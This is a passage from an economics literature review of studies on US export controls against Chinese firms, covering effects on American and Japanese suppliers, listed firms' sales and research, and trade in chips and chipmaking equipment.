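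Some "non-listed" customers may have been closely tied to a listed company. A circuit-board maker that sells to Huawei needs fewer American parts when Huawei builds fewer phones, and a subsidiary that BIS has not listed separately may count as non-listed in the data.

Part of the measured effect may come from the database, FactSet Revere, which depends heavily on what companies disclose. After a listing, an American supplier has a reason to stop naming Chinese customers on its website or in press releases, even if it still sells to them. The database could then show a continuing relationship as ended, or miss a new one.

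Using customs records, Jinji, Ito and Matsuura (2025) found in *The impact of US export controls on firms’ export behavior* that Japanese exporters sold much less to Chinese firms after BIS listed those firms. The exporters then sold more to non-listed Chinese firms, whereas the American suppliers had pulled back from them. These results suggest that the scanner maker in the earlier example, which shares a chip supplier with the listed server maker, would lose supply if that supplier is American and gain supply if it is Japanese.

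The contrast between American and Japanese suppliers fits explanations specific to American suppliers better than a general alarm about trade with China, which should have made Japanese exporters pull back too. Much of what Japanese firms sell falls outside American jurisdiction, so they have less to fear from resale and less need for expensive checks. Chinese buyers also have less reason to see them as unreliable. Neither the Japanese study nor the FactSet Revere data can show whether American sellers or their Chinese customers ended the relationships. This matters for policy because clearer rules might reassure a cautious seller but would not bring back a buyer who has found a Chinese supplier.

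### Japanese parts makers and Huawei

A control can also hurt suppliers whose own products it doesn't restrict. In *The Collateral Damage of US Export Control Regulations on Japanese Suppliers’ Exports*, Hayakawa and Ito (2025) studied this effect on Japanese firms that supplied Huawei. These firms made many of Huawei's parts, but not the cutting-edge chips that the United States wanted to keep from it. In *The ripple beyond borders*, a summary of the study, Hayakawa and Ito note that Japanese firms supplied more of the parts in Huawei's P30 Pro phone by number than firms from any other country, but came second to Chinese firms by value.

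The shock reached the parts makers through Huawei. After BIS extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020, Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers stopped selling Huawei advanced chips that September. Without processors, Huawei needed fewer of the parts used alongside them, just as the listed server maker in the earlier example needed fewer circuit boards. The parts makers are first-degree partners of Huawei but two links from the chipmakers whose sales the rule blocked.

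Hayakawa and Ito identified 17 major Japanese suppliers of Huawei and followed them and their affiliates from 2016 to 2021. They compared these firms with other Japanese makers of telecommunications equipment and electronic components that had exported directly to China before the listing. Because Huawei tends to choose large, productive suppliers, they gave the most weight to comparison firms that resembled the 17 in size and other characteristics in 2018.

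Exports to China by Huawei's suppliers fell in 2020 relative to the comparison firms. Sales to unrelated Chinese companies fell more than shipments to the suppliers' own Chinese affiliates, as one would expect if Huawei had cut its orders. For most suppliers, exports to unrelated Chinese companies had recovered by 2021, but suppliers that spent heavily on research exported even less that year.

Hayakawa and Ito have interpreted this last result in two ways. In their summary, they suggest that research-intensive firms make parts to order for Huawei and need time to adapt them for other buyers. In the revised abstract of the full study, they instead emphasise caution, because research-intensive suppliers were especially quick to sell more in Japan and other Asian countries, which suggests that they chose to rely less on China. The second interpretation seems to fit better, since a firm whose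 parts suit only Huawei should also have struggled to find buyers in the rest of Asia. Both could be true if different firms account for the two results.

Despite the lost exports, the suppliers' total sales held steady or grew relative to the comparison firms. The Japanese summary accompanying the June 2026 revision by Hayakawa and Ito describes the increase as statistically significant. Part of the growth came from exports to the suppliers' own affiliates outside China. The data do not show where those affiliates sent the goods next, so some may still have reached China.

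American suppliers, by contrast, lost 8 percent of their revenue. The Japanese firms lost one customer's orders but could sell the same parts to anyone else, including Huawei's Chinese competitors, who were taking over its share of the phone market. American firms lost the right to sell to the target and also did less business with other Chinese buyers. The studies also differ in method, since the Japanese one covers one target and ends in 2021, while the American one covers many targets and follows suppliers for three years.

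The Japanese evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. The affected group contains only 17 firms and their affiliates, so one or two unusual companies could change the result. Huawei's chip shortage also may not explain the whole shock. The chipmakers stopped selling to Huawei only in September 2020, so the shortage can explain at most part of a fall measured over the whole year. The foreign direct product rule for Huawei also covers more than advanced chips, so it may have directly blocked some of what the 17 firms sold.

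### Suppliers that stayed, left or started selling

The studies so far treat affected suppliers as one group, although many kept selling to Huawei under licence or sold it goods that the rules did not cover. Bai and Li (2026), in *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*, divide the American suppliers in their sample into 15 that kept supplying Huawei through 2023, 14 that stopped along the way and 10 that began selling to it in 2020 or 2021. They compare each group with 506 American competitors that never supplied Huawei. They date the effect of the controls from 2020 because BIS had repeatedly issued temporary licences before then, which let much of the trade continue.

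They measure performance by return on assets, which is operating profit before depreciation as a percentage of the firm's total assets. The average in their data is about 6 percent.

| Group | Firms | Change in return on assets relative to competitors | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 39 | 0.0 points | −2.5 to +2.4 |
| Stayed | 15 | −1.2 points | −4.9 to +2.6 |
| Left | 14 | −0.5 points | −3.2 to +2.4 |
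| Started selling | 10 | +4.5 points | +1.8 to +7.3 |

Bai and Li's estimate of zero for all suppliers is consistent with the New York Fed study, which found that operating profit fell by 1.6 percent of assets. A fall of 1.6 points is well within their range for all suppliers, and also within the ranges for those that stayed and those that left. The Fed study also covers only firms that were already selling to the target when BIS listed it, whereas Bai and Li's overall figure includes newcomers. The other two groups average a loss of about 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few firms.

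Bai and Li explain the pattern by comparing a supplier's decision with an investment that is costly to reverse. When the rules keep changing, a firm may prefer to wait in case they ease. Firms with good alternatives have less reason to wait, which fits the finding that suppliers with more customers in Huawei's industry were more likely to leave. Those that started selling tended to have little debt, which let them take a risk on a customer that BIS might cut off at any time. Spending on lobbying did not predict either choice.

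The firms that left were the ones with somewhere else to sell, which helps to explain why leaving did not seem to cost them much. Bai and Li warn against assuming that any supplier could leave as cheaply, and they caution that the groups are small.

Their estimates probably also miss some of the loss. They measure each departing firm's change in profit from the year before it left, which was 2020 or later. By then the controls had already limited what it could sell to Huawei, so its starting profit may have been low. They also exclude firms that left in 2020, because there was too little data on them. Those firms left just as the rules became strict and may have lost the most.

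The newcomers' gain is the only clear effect in the table, and it is hard to attribute to Huawei because Bai and Li observe each company's total profit but not its sales to Huawei. A rise of 4.5 points on an average of 6 is very large for a firm that has added one customer, unless that customer makes up much of its business. Demand for electronics also boomed after 2020, and firms with little debt and a product that Huawei wanted may have been well placed to profit from the boom anyway. Bai and Li compare the newcomers with competitors in the same markets to reduce this problem, but with ten firms they cannot rule out the boom as an explanation.

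## Firm-level studies of the listed Chinese firms and their suppliers

American suppliers lost revenue after BIS listed their Chinese customers, but the suppliers' accounts do not show how much the customers lost. A listed firm that soon finds an equally good supplier would keep its sales. Researchers have looked for signs of this in Chinese company accounts, customs records and patents, but they disagree about how much listed firms shrank and whether those firms did more research.

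### Sales, jobs and assets after a listing

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, use accounts from 2012 to 2024 in Orbis, a commercial database of company finances. As in the New York Fed study of American suppliers, they compare each year's newly listed firms only with firms that BIS had not yet listed. They use the year before the listing as the baseline and give most weight to comparison firms that resembled the listed ones that year.

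The result measures how much lower a listed firm's sales are than they would have been without the listing, not how much they fell. If its sales go from 100 to 90 while similar firms' sales go from 100 to 150, the loss is 40 percent.

Over the five years after a listing, the average gap was 58 percent for revenue, 33 percent for employment and 36 percent for total assets. The revenue gap grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure covers only firms that BIS listed before 2020. These percentages may be too high, because Albertson and colleagues estimate in logarithms and do not describe converting the results to percentages. If they did not convert them, the 58 percent gap is actually 44 percent and the 82 percent gap is 56 percent.

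The solvency ratio, the share of a firm's assets funded by its own capital, hardly changed. The firms seem to have shrunk without coming close to bankruptcy, but this is partly because of how the sample was chosen. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough data, and each needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, so the sample leaves out any firm that failed quickly.

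A listing restricts what a firm can buy, so it is not obvious why its sales fall so much. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the firm may be unable to fill its orders, or that its products may get worse without American parts. Customers may also take the listing as a warning and leave. A firm could lose customers this way even if it replaced every American part, so the fall in revenue does not directly measure the share of lost supply that was offset. Revenue fell soonest at firms that make electronics and computers. Costs rose at the electronics firms, which is consistent with paying more for substitute parts, but these groups contain few firms.

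BIS does not choose firms at random, which is the main difficulty in all studies of listings. Before they were listed, the firms in the Orbis data had average yearly revenue of 700 million yuan (about $100 million), five times the average for other firms in the same industries. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) found in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* that, among companies on China's stock markets, BIS was more likely to list those with high income per worker and large government subsidies. Weighting makes the listed firms and the comparison firms more alike, and Albertson and colleagues find that the two groups were on similar paths before the listings. But weighting cannot remove the effect of whatever made BIS act when it did. If BIS lists a firm because it has just won a large military contract, the contract will raise later sales and hide some of the harm from the listing.

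Other errors would exaggerate the harm. If a listed camera maker loses sales of 20 and an unlisted rival picks them up, the gap between the two firms grows by 40, twice the listed firm's loss. Sales may also move to an affiliate that BIS has not listed, or to a business the firm has sold, as Huawei sold Honor. Albertson and colleagues cannot track these sales.

Hayakawa and Yang find much less harm. In the year of the listing, sanctioned companies' income was within about 2 percent of similar companies' income. A year later it was 8 percent lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This is partly because they study only companies traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen, which tend to be large. The listed firms in Orbis had about 640 employees on average, while a typical listed company in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, which also covers the Chinese stock markets, had about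 3,200. Hayakawa and Yang also count every traded company in a corporate group as sanctioned once BIS lists any member, which would dilute the measured effect if some of those companies faced no restriction themselves. Their figures end a year after the listing, when some firms may still have been using up their stockpiles. A listing probably does serious harm to a mid-sized firm, while a large group can absorb at least the first year of it.

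### Whether other suppliers filled the gap

According to a summary by Albertson and colleagues, Crosignani and colleagues found that the targeted listed firms formed new links with Chinese and other non-American suppliers, which offset the loss of American ones. This fits their finding that the targets' existing non-American suppliers, such as ASML, earned more revenue. But a count of suppliers does not show how much the new ones delivered or the quality of their products, and the large falls in revenue in the Orbis data suggest that they often did not fully replace the American ones.

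Customs records come closer to measuring quantities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that modelled sabotage, used them in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* to study a 2007 American rule. The rule required a licence for certain products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. After public comments, BIS dropped 18 of the 77 product categories in its draft, such as gear-cutting machines, and kept 59, such as lathes, jet engines and telephone switching equipment. Liu and colleagues compare Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with those that had imported only from the 18. The table shows how imports of the controlled products changed.

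| Source of the controlled products | Share of firms buying before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27% | −18 points | −89.5% |
| Other countries | 46% | −4 points | −7% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Anywhere abroad | 53% | −10 points | −55.4% |

The offset share for imports is the rise in purchases from other countries divided by the fall in purchases from the United States. Purchases from other countries did not rise, so the share is about zero in these estimates.

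The shares of firms allow a rough check because all three rows cover the same firms. Out of every 100 firms, about 18 stopped buying from the United States and 10 stopped buying from anywhere abroad. The other 8 of the 18, or about 45 percent, still had a foreign supplier. Since the share of firms buying from other countries fell slightly, most of the 8 probably already had that supplier.

The changes in value cannot give an exact offset share, because each row covers a different set of observations and Liu and colleagues use a transformation, similar to a logarithm, that gives heavy weight to firms that go from a small purchase to none. If the percentages described total dollars, they would imply that the United States supplied about three-fifths of the controlled imports, although many more firms bought them elsewhere. The estimate for other countries also depends on the method. It is a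 fall of 59 percent when Liu and colleagues match firms more closely, and a rise of 51 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, under a third method.

The size of the fall in American imports is also in doubt. By definition, the comparison firms had bought none of the 59 products before 2007, so their purchases could only rise, whereas some of the affected firms would have stopped buying anyway. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by also comparing products instead of firms. Relative to the products that BIS dropped, imports of controlled products then fall by about 42 percent from the United States and about 40 percent from other countries. Both estimates are imprecise, but they also show no sign that other countries filled the gap.

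One reason may be how BIS chose the products. When it decided which categories to drop, it considered whether buyers could get them from other countries, so the 59 it kept were probably harder to replace than the 18 it dropped.

The customs data do not cover purchases from Chinese makers, so the total offset share could be higher. The affected firms' sales fell by only about 3 percent relative to the comparison firms, which suggests that most of them found Chinese substitutes, did without, or had never needed much of the controlled product. The Orbis study finds much more harm, partly because a listing covers nearly everything under American jurisdiction rather than 59 categories for military use.

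### Research at the controlled firms

Officials and executives disagree about whether controls speed up Chinese innovation. Liu and colleagues quote Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, who said in 2024 that Chinese technology was years behind and the controls were working. They also quote René Haas, head of the chip-design company Arm, who warned in 2025 that controls force other ecosystems to develop. Both could be right, since China could be years behind and still be catching up faster because of the controls.

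Hayakawa and Yang explain why theory does not settle the question. Chinese firms have tended to use imported technology alongside their own research, so losing that technology can stall projects, and lower profits leave less to spend on new ones. A firm whose technology is already close to the best foreign technology may instead develop the missing part itself. Stockpiles, purchases through unlisted firms and government subsidies may also offset so much of the loss that the firm changes nothing.

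The studies of patents and of research and development (R&D) spending have conflicting results. Another study, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025), followed the patents of 182 listed firms.

| Study | Control | Compared with | Change at the controlled firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 product rule | Importers of the products that BIS dropped | R&D up 49%, patent applications up 41% |
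| *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* | Listings up to 2023 | Other traded companies | R&D and patents up |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Listings, 2018–2022 | Similar traded companies | No detectable change in R&D |
| Cao and colleagues | Listings up to 2021 | Firms with similar patent records | Fewer patents, with fewer citations |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measure. Hayakawa and Yang point out that earlier studies often divided R&D by total assets, a ratio that can rise when assets fall even if a firm does no more research. In their closely matched comparison, assets fell by about 6 percent after a listing while R&D did not change detectably. The fall in assets disappears under their second method, but the problem with the ratio does not depend on that result.

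Patent counts differ just as much between studies. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary paper by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, counts all patents in a Chinese database, including minor ones. Cao and colleagues count only invention patents, and judge their quality by citations to the versions filed in America, in Europe or under the international system. They trace the decline mainly to less work with American inventors, and find that firms that already had many patents lost less. A firm that files more minor patents at home but invents less with American partners would appear to gain in the first study and lose in the second.

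The choice of comparison group probably matters more. In Liu, Ruan and Zheng's data, listed companies filed an average of 32 patents a year and other traded companies filed 16. The study's patent estimate allows for differences between industries and years but not for lasting differences between individual firms. The estimated increase of 66 to 97 percent could therefore largely be a gap that already existed when BIS chose the firms. The clearest gain is in granted invention patents, and some of those grants must come from applications filed before the listing.

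Their R&D estimate does follow each firm over time, but it is in yuan. Listed companies spent an average of 684 million yuan a year on R&D, and the others spent 199 million. If both groups increased spending by 10 percent, the average listed company would add about 48 million yuan more than the average unlisted one, and the estimate could count this difference as an effect of the listing. Hayakawa and Yang measure percentage changes and match companies on productivity, subsidies and other characteristics, so their finding of no change is more reliable for the period it covers.

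But that period ends a year after the listing, and research takes longer to respond. In the 2007 study, the effect on R&D and patents grew over several years. Albertson and colleagues found that the value of listed firms' intangible assets, which include patents, fell after the listing and partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years. Research at listed firms could therefore rise later.

The 2007 results are strong evidence that a control can change what firms research, but weaker evidence that it makes them spend more on R&D. When Liu and colleagues match firms more closely, patents still rise, but the increase in R&D shrinks to about 10 percent and is no longer distinguishable from zero. With another method, the R&D increase persists but the increase in total patents does not. Patents related to the controlled products rise in every version. Chinese patenting boomed from 2007 to 2011,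 most of all in telecommunications and computers, according to research that Hayakawa and Yang cite. Products in those fields were common among the 59 and rare among the 18. The closely matched comparison allows for different trends across industries, so the boom probably does not explain all of the rise in patents.

A rise in spending is not enough to settle the question. Huawei's R&D budget grew from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before its listing, to 161.5 billion in 2022. It grew about 12 percent a year over that period, compared with about 19 percent a year from 2015 to 2018.

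Subsidies may have kept research going at other listed firms. Hayakawa and Yang find that government subsidies rose by about a quarter in the year of the listing, mainly at firms that faced a presumption of denial. Firms whose licences BIS reviewed case by case instead built up their inventories by about 15 percent. The increase in subsidies did not clearly last into the following year, so the listing's effect on research could change once the subsidies and inventories run out.

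### Gains at Chinese suppliers

A Chinese parts maker has a simpler reason than a listed firm to do more research. It loses no inputs, and a customer that can no longer buy American parts may want its parts instead.

Liu and colleagues found that Chinese suppliers of the 59 controlled products applied for 361 percent more patents related to those products after 2007. The percentage is large because the average supplier started with only roughly 0.02 related applications a year. That rose to 0.09, an increase of about 95 applications a year across all 1,321 suppliers. The suppliers' total patents and R&D spending did not rise detectably, so they seem to have redirected their research more than they expanded it.

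Even this small gain may be overstated. Liu and colleagues took the supplier links from 2014 tax invoices and assumed they had existed since 2000. A firm that developed a good substitute in 2009 and won new customers with it would appear in their data as a long-standing supplier that the rule had made more inventive. Firms that tried and failed to do so would be less likely to appear at all.

Investors also seem to have expected Chinese suppliers to gain from listings. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, the shares of 62 Chinese suppliers of listed firms rose an average of 3.5 percent relative to the market over the 11 trading days around the announcement, while American suppliers' shares fell. About a third of the rise came before the announcement, and the 2.3 percent gain from the announcement day onwards is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

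Liu, Ruan and Zheng give conflicting accounts of whether these suppliers became more inventive. In the abstract of their January 2025 draft they report more patents, but in their tables the suppliers' patent applications do not change detectably, and their granted invention patents fall by a third to a half. On their later conference poster, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, they report a rise led by state-owned firms but do not give its size. The sample may be part of the problem, because only 74 of the 126 suppliers they identified had supplied the listed firm before BIS acted. Including the rest selects for firms good enough to win its business afterwards. The most consistent sign of a benefit is profitability, which rose by 0.3 to 0.9 percent of assets, though only the higher estimate is distinguishable from zero.

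These suppliers are first-degree partners of the listed firm. Liu, Ruan and Zheng also study other firms in the suppliers' industries. Most of these have no recorded link to the listed firm, so any gains they made would be the closest the study comes to measuring second-degree gains. These firms employed about 10 percent more people after the listings. Their patent applications rose by 59 percent in one statistical model and fell slightly in the other. The second model is more convincing because it accounts for lasting differences between industries in how much they patent. Non-listed companies that imported the same American products as the listed firms also increased their R&D, and their profitability rose a little. They may have been taking sales from the listed firms or preparing to be listed themselves.

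Cao and colleagues use patent citations to trace these effects, treating one field of technology as upstream of another if the second field's patents cite the first's. After listings in a field, Chinese firms in upstream fields filed modestly more patents, and those in downstream fields filed fewer. According to Liu, Ruan and Zheng's summary, *Mapping US–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) similarly found that sanctions on upstream fields reduced Chinese firms' innovation, productivity and profits, while sanctions on downstream fields increased them.

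A study that averages upstream and downstream firms could find no spillover even if both effects were large, because opposite effects can cancel out. These results are based on citations rather than sales, so they do not show how much money second-degree firms gained or lost.

### More patents do not mean more chips

Even if controls did increase Chinese patenting, this would not show that the targeted firms had replaced what they lost. A firm can apply to patent an excellent processor without having access to a factory that can make it in quantity.

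Patents are also only loosely linked to products. Liu and colleagues used a language model and manual checks to match patent classes to the 59 controlled categories, some of which are very broad. A patent in a matched class could concern a small improvement to a product that Chinese firms already made.

R&D spending is also a poor measure of replacement. Suppose a firm used to buy an American component for 10 million yuan a year and now spends 30 million a year developing its own. Its R&D spending has risen, but the firm is worse off until its own component works as well as the American one. If it ever does, the firm will no longer need the American supplier, but that may happen years after the period these studies cover.

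## Customs data on sales by other countries

Customs records log the value, destination and product code of each shipment. Researchers can also use them to study the country-wide controls of 2022 and 2023, which the studies of Entity List entries leave out. The results differ sharply between chips and chipmaking machines.

### The Joint Research Centre study

The broadest of these studies comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, follow monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between January 2017 and August 2024. Their 32 product codes cover chipmaking equipment (17), chips and their parts (13) and wafers (2). They examine four American measures that applied to the whole of China and leave out Entity List entries.

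| Measure | Chip codes affected | Equipment codes affected |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020: goods for military use | 1 | 0 |
| August 2022: Nvidia's A100 and H100 | 5 | 0 |
| October 2022: advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | 11 | 5 |
| November 2023: tighter version of the October 2022 rules | 11 | 5 |

Bonnet and colleagues extend difference-in-differences by comparing controlled with uncontrolled products, and China with other destinations, before and after each measure. Suppose a country's sales of controlled tools to China rise by 80 percent and its sales of uncontrolled tools to China rise by 20 percent. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 gives 1.5. If the same calculation for its sales to the rest of the world gives 1.1, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.1, a rise of 36 percent.

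The model gives each effect as a coefficient b, and the percentage change is e^b − 1. A coefficient at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Exporter | Equipment: coefficient (standard error) | Change | Chips: coefficient (standard error) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.174 (0.116) | +19% | −0.243 (0.125) | −22% |
| Six others together | 0.508 (0.094) | +66% | 0.002 (0.065) | 0% |
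| European Union | 0.872 (0.134) | +139% | −0.080 (0.135) | −8% |
| Singapore | 0.662 (0.199) | +94% | 0.313 (0.147) | +37% |
| Japan | 0.501 (0.141) | +65% | −0.178 (0.097) | −16% |
| South Korea | 0.218 (0.201) | +24% | 0.160 (0.200) | +17% |
| Malaysia | 0.101 (0.224) | +11% | 0.011 (0.152) | +1% |
| Taiwan | −0.474 (0.162) | −38% | −0.298 (0.111) | −26% |

American chip sales to China fell by about 22 percent, with a 95 percent range of zero to 39 percent. Bonnet and colleagues liken this to an export tax of about 4 percent, assuming that each 1 percent of tax reduces exports by 5 percent. That comparison understates how strict the control was, because BIS blocked the best chips and left ordinary ones alone, and the estimate averages over both.

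Other countries' equipment sales to China rose by about $11.5 billion a year, or 66 percent, from a base of roughly $17 billion. The estimated increase is 23 percent when every trade flow counts equally, so the largest sellers must account for much of the 66 percent. It is 37 percent when Bonnet and colleagues allow Chinese demand for each broad group of products to change from month to month. All three estimates are distinguishable from zero. After the 2007 rule on goods for the Chinese military, by contrast, there was no sign that other countries sold China more of the restricted products.

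Taiwan is the only exporter whose sales of both chips and equipment clearly fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to its close ties with the American industry, since TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and other American designers.

### Why sales of chips and tools moved differently

Chinese factories already made many ordinary chips and were adding capacity, so a buyer that lost access to an American chip could sometimes buy a Chinese one instead. But China makes few advanced chipmaking tools, so a new factory has to import most of them.

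American law also covers foreign chips more fully than foreign chipmaking tools. The foreign direct product rule can block sales of the advanced chips that TSMC and Samsung make, but a Dutch or Japanese tool may contain too little American technology for the rule to apply.

Tools also stay useful longer than AI processors, so buyers who expect a control have a stronger reason to buy tools early. A factory can use a lithography machine for many years, while an AI processor is behind the newest models after two. The chip controls probably also added to demand for tools, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips has more reason to build factories.

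### Replacement, stockpiling or new factories

If Chinese factories bought Dutch and Japanese tools instead of American ones, those sales undid part of the American control. If they were stockpiling before the Dutch and Japanese governments imposed their own controls, the surge in sales should fade. If they were equipping new factories to make older chips, much of the surge would have happened without the American control.

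The 66 percent rise in other countries' equipment sales overstates the case for replacement, because American sales did not detectably fall. They might still have grown faster without the controls. If they would have risen by 66 percent too, instead of 19 percent, American firms missed out on sales worth 47 percent of their earlier level. This estimate is probably too high, because the other countries' growth includes any orders they took from American firms.

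Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, reports a much larger loss, a 63 percent fall in American equipment exports to China after October 2022. Two features of the study help reconcile the two results. Hayakawa's model controls for China's monthly demand for each product, so it measures American sales relative to other countries' sales to China, and flat American sales in a fast-growing market count as a decline. The data also end in September 2023, when American sales had only begun to recover.

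Most of the Dutch sales can't have replaced sales of American tools. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, report that lithography machines made up 99 percent of China's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands in 2022, and no American company makes a comparable machine. A Chinese factory can't use a Dutch lithography machine in place of an American etching tool, though it can use one to make chips that replace American chips.

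The timing suggests stockpiling. Bonnet and colleagues find that other countries' equipment sales to China were 9 to 19 percent lower in the first three months after a control than in the month before it. By the eighth to tenth months, sales had roughly doubled or more. For tools that BIS first controlled in October 2022, those months are June to August 2023, just before the Dutch rules took effect and around the start of the Japanese ones. Hayakawa finds that Japanese sales between April and July 2023 were 80 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The average price per machine roughly doubled, while the number of machines did not clearly change. Hayakawa suggests that buyers expected a shortage, but they may also have been choosing the most advanced models while they still could.

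On March 31, 2023, Japan's trade ministry announced its own controls, under which exporters would need an individual licence to send 23 types of chipmaking and inspection equipment to about 160 countries, including China. The rule took effect on July 23. Sales to 42 other countries could continue under general licences. Relative to sales to those 42, Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 21 percent after the announcement and were 75 percent higher once the rule was in force. Part of that relative increase comes from a fall in sales to Taiwan, one of the 42.

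Japan's statistics have one code for all this equipment, but China's have ten, which show where the rule may have had an effect. China's imports from Japan of machines that coat wafers by physical vapour deposition fell by 65 percent. Imports of step-and-repeat aligners, a type of lithography machine, rose to about five times their expected level. Hayakawa and colleagues think these aligners were probably older models outside the rule, which Chinese factories can use to make power chips for electric cars. An earlier study of Japan's controls, Hayakawa, Ito and colleagues' *The impact of the strengthening of export controls on Japanese exports* (2023), also found no significant effect on the country's exports between 2017 and 2021.

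Like the aligners, China's own output is evidence for new factories making older chips. China's share of world chip production rose sharply during 2023, and Bonnet and colleagues link the rise to plants that the government had long planned. A state investment fund had put in about $20 billion in its first phase and $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019. China's exports of the controlled types of chip fell by about 18 percent, so the extra chips seem to have gone to Chinese customers.

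The evidence best fits a building boom that the threat of further controls brought forward. Replacement of American tools probably explains a smaller part. If Chinese industrial policy raised demand for the same tools that BIS chose to restrict, the 66 percent would include that demand as well as the effect of the controls.

Replacement is easier to see where buyers have close substitutes. Makioka and Zhang (2024) report in *The impact of export controls on international trade* that after Japan tightened controls on sales of chipmaking inputs to South Korea in 2019, Korean buyers turned to Belgium, the United States and Taiwan, and production in South Korea rose.

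### ASML before and after the Dutch licence rules

ASML sells two main kinds of lithography machine. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older and do most of the lithography in ordinary chip factories. In March 2023 the government announced that the more advanced DUV models would also need an export licence from September 1.

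Hayakawa estimates that Dutch equipment sales to China fell by 61 percent after the American rules of October 2022. From April 2023 they rose to nearly four times that reduced level, about 50 percent above their level before the rules. These sales consist of a few very expensive machines, so monthly figures swing widely.

Sales rose further after the Dutch rule took effect. In the last four months of 2023, Chinese imports in the main customs category for Dutch lithography machines were about six times as high as Hayakawa and colleagues' model would otherwise predict. The Dutch government had let ASML keep shipping DUV machines until the end of the year, and the data end in December, so they can't show the licence rule's effect once it applied in full.

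ASML's own figures cover later years. China provided 47 percent of its sales of new machines in the third quarter of 2024 and 42 percent a year later, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*. The Edge Singapore reports 27 percent for the second quarter of 2025, so the share can change quickly. Two years after the licence rule began, China was still ASML's largest market. ASML could still sell some DUV machines there in late 2025, including the NXT:1980Di, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

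In October 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he expected sales to China to fall significantly in 2026 after very strong sales in 2024 and 2025. ASML (2025) still expected total sales in 2026 to be at least as high as in 2025, and by July 2026 ASML (2026) was forecasting €43 billion to €45 billion for the year. A fall in Chinese orders would be consistent with earlier stockpiling, but buyers elsewhere, many of them investing in AI, have more than made up for it.

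### Korean memory chips

South Korea is an example of how a control can reduce sales of chips it may not cover. About 72 percent of its memory exports went to China and Hong Kong in 2022. Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, use monthly Korean data by ten-digit product code up to March 2024. After October 2022, chip exports to China fell by 13.7 percent relative to other Korean exports, and memory exports fell by 31.9 percent. The number of memory chips exported did not change, but their average price fell by 34.6 percent.

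Kim and Cho conclude that Korean firms switched to less advanced memory to stay within the rules. But the October 2022 rules mainly targeted AI processors and chipmaking equipment, and BIS did not restrict high-bandwidth memory until December 2024. Chinese server makers that could not get advanced processors may have needed less of the expensive memory that goes with them. Or the AI boom may have raised the price of the memory that South Korea sold elsewhere, which would widen the price gap with sales to China even if Chinese buyers kept ordering the same chips.

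Hayakawa also finds that Korean memory exports to China fell by 31 percent after October 2022, again through lower prices. After the foreign direct product rule was tightened in 2020, Hayakawa finds a 39 percent fall, but Kim and Cho find a 33 percent rise. Hayakawa compares Korean sellers with other countries' sellers to China, while Kim and Cho use only Korean exports, so both results could be right if Korean firms sold more memory to China but lost market share. Bonnet and colleagues, who count all types of chip together, find no clear change in Korean sales.

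### What customs codes leave out

These studies all depend on codes that officials designed for collecting tariffs. A single six-digit code for "processors and controllers" covers both a leading AI processor and the controller in a washing machine. Kim and Cho tried to narrow their data by matching Korean codes to the control numbers that BIS gives restricted items. The matched codes still covered 92 percent of Korean chip exports to China, and the official Korean database had no code matching the control number for advanced AI chips.

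Some AI chips are not recorded under the customs codes for chips. Hayakawa looks for Nvidia's processors under the code for computer parts, which is not among the 32 codes that Bonnet and colleagues use. Taiwan's exports to China under that code rose by about 26 percent after the United States restricted the A100 and H100 in August 2022, which Hayakawa attributes to Nvidia's slower A800 and H800. The 22 percent fall in American chip exports is therefore a poor measure of how many AI chips China lost.

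The records also show which country receives a machine but not which factory uses it. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2024), from the South Korean research institute KIEP, reports a 32.5 percent fall in China's imports of chipmaking equipment. The fall was concentrated in regions with advanced production or foreign-owned plants, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. Some of the lost sales were therefore probably to Korean companies, which the controls were not meant to weaken. National totals would hide such a fall if factories making older chips elsewhere in China were buying more equipment.

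Goods that pass through trading hubs also complicate the data. More than 90 percent of the American goods that Hong Kong re-exports go to mainland China, so Hayakawa counts the two as one destination. Southeast Asia is harder to handle. Bonnet and colleagues find that equipment sales there from the six non-American exporters also rose, by 21 to 36 percent. Some of these tools may have gone on to China, but others may have gone to new factories in the region. American chip exports to Southeast Asia did not detectably change, but this does not rule out smuggling of AI chips, because many of them ship from Taiwan and under other customs codes.

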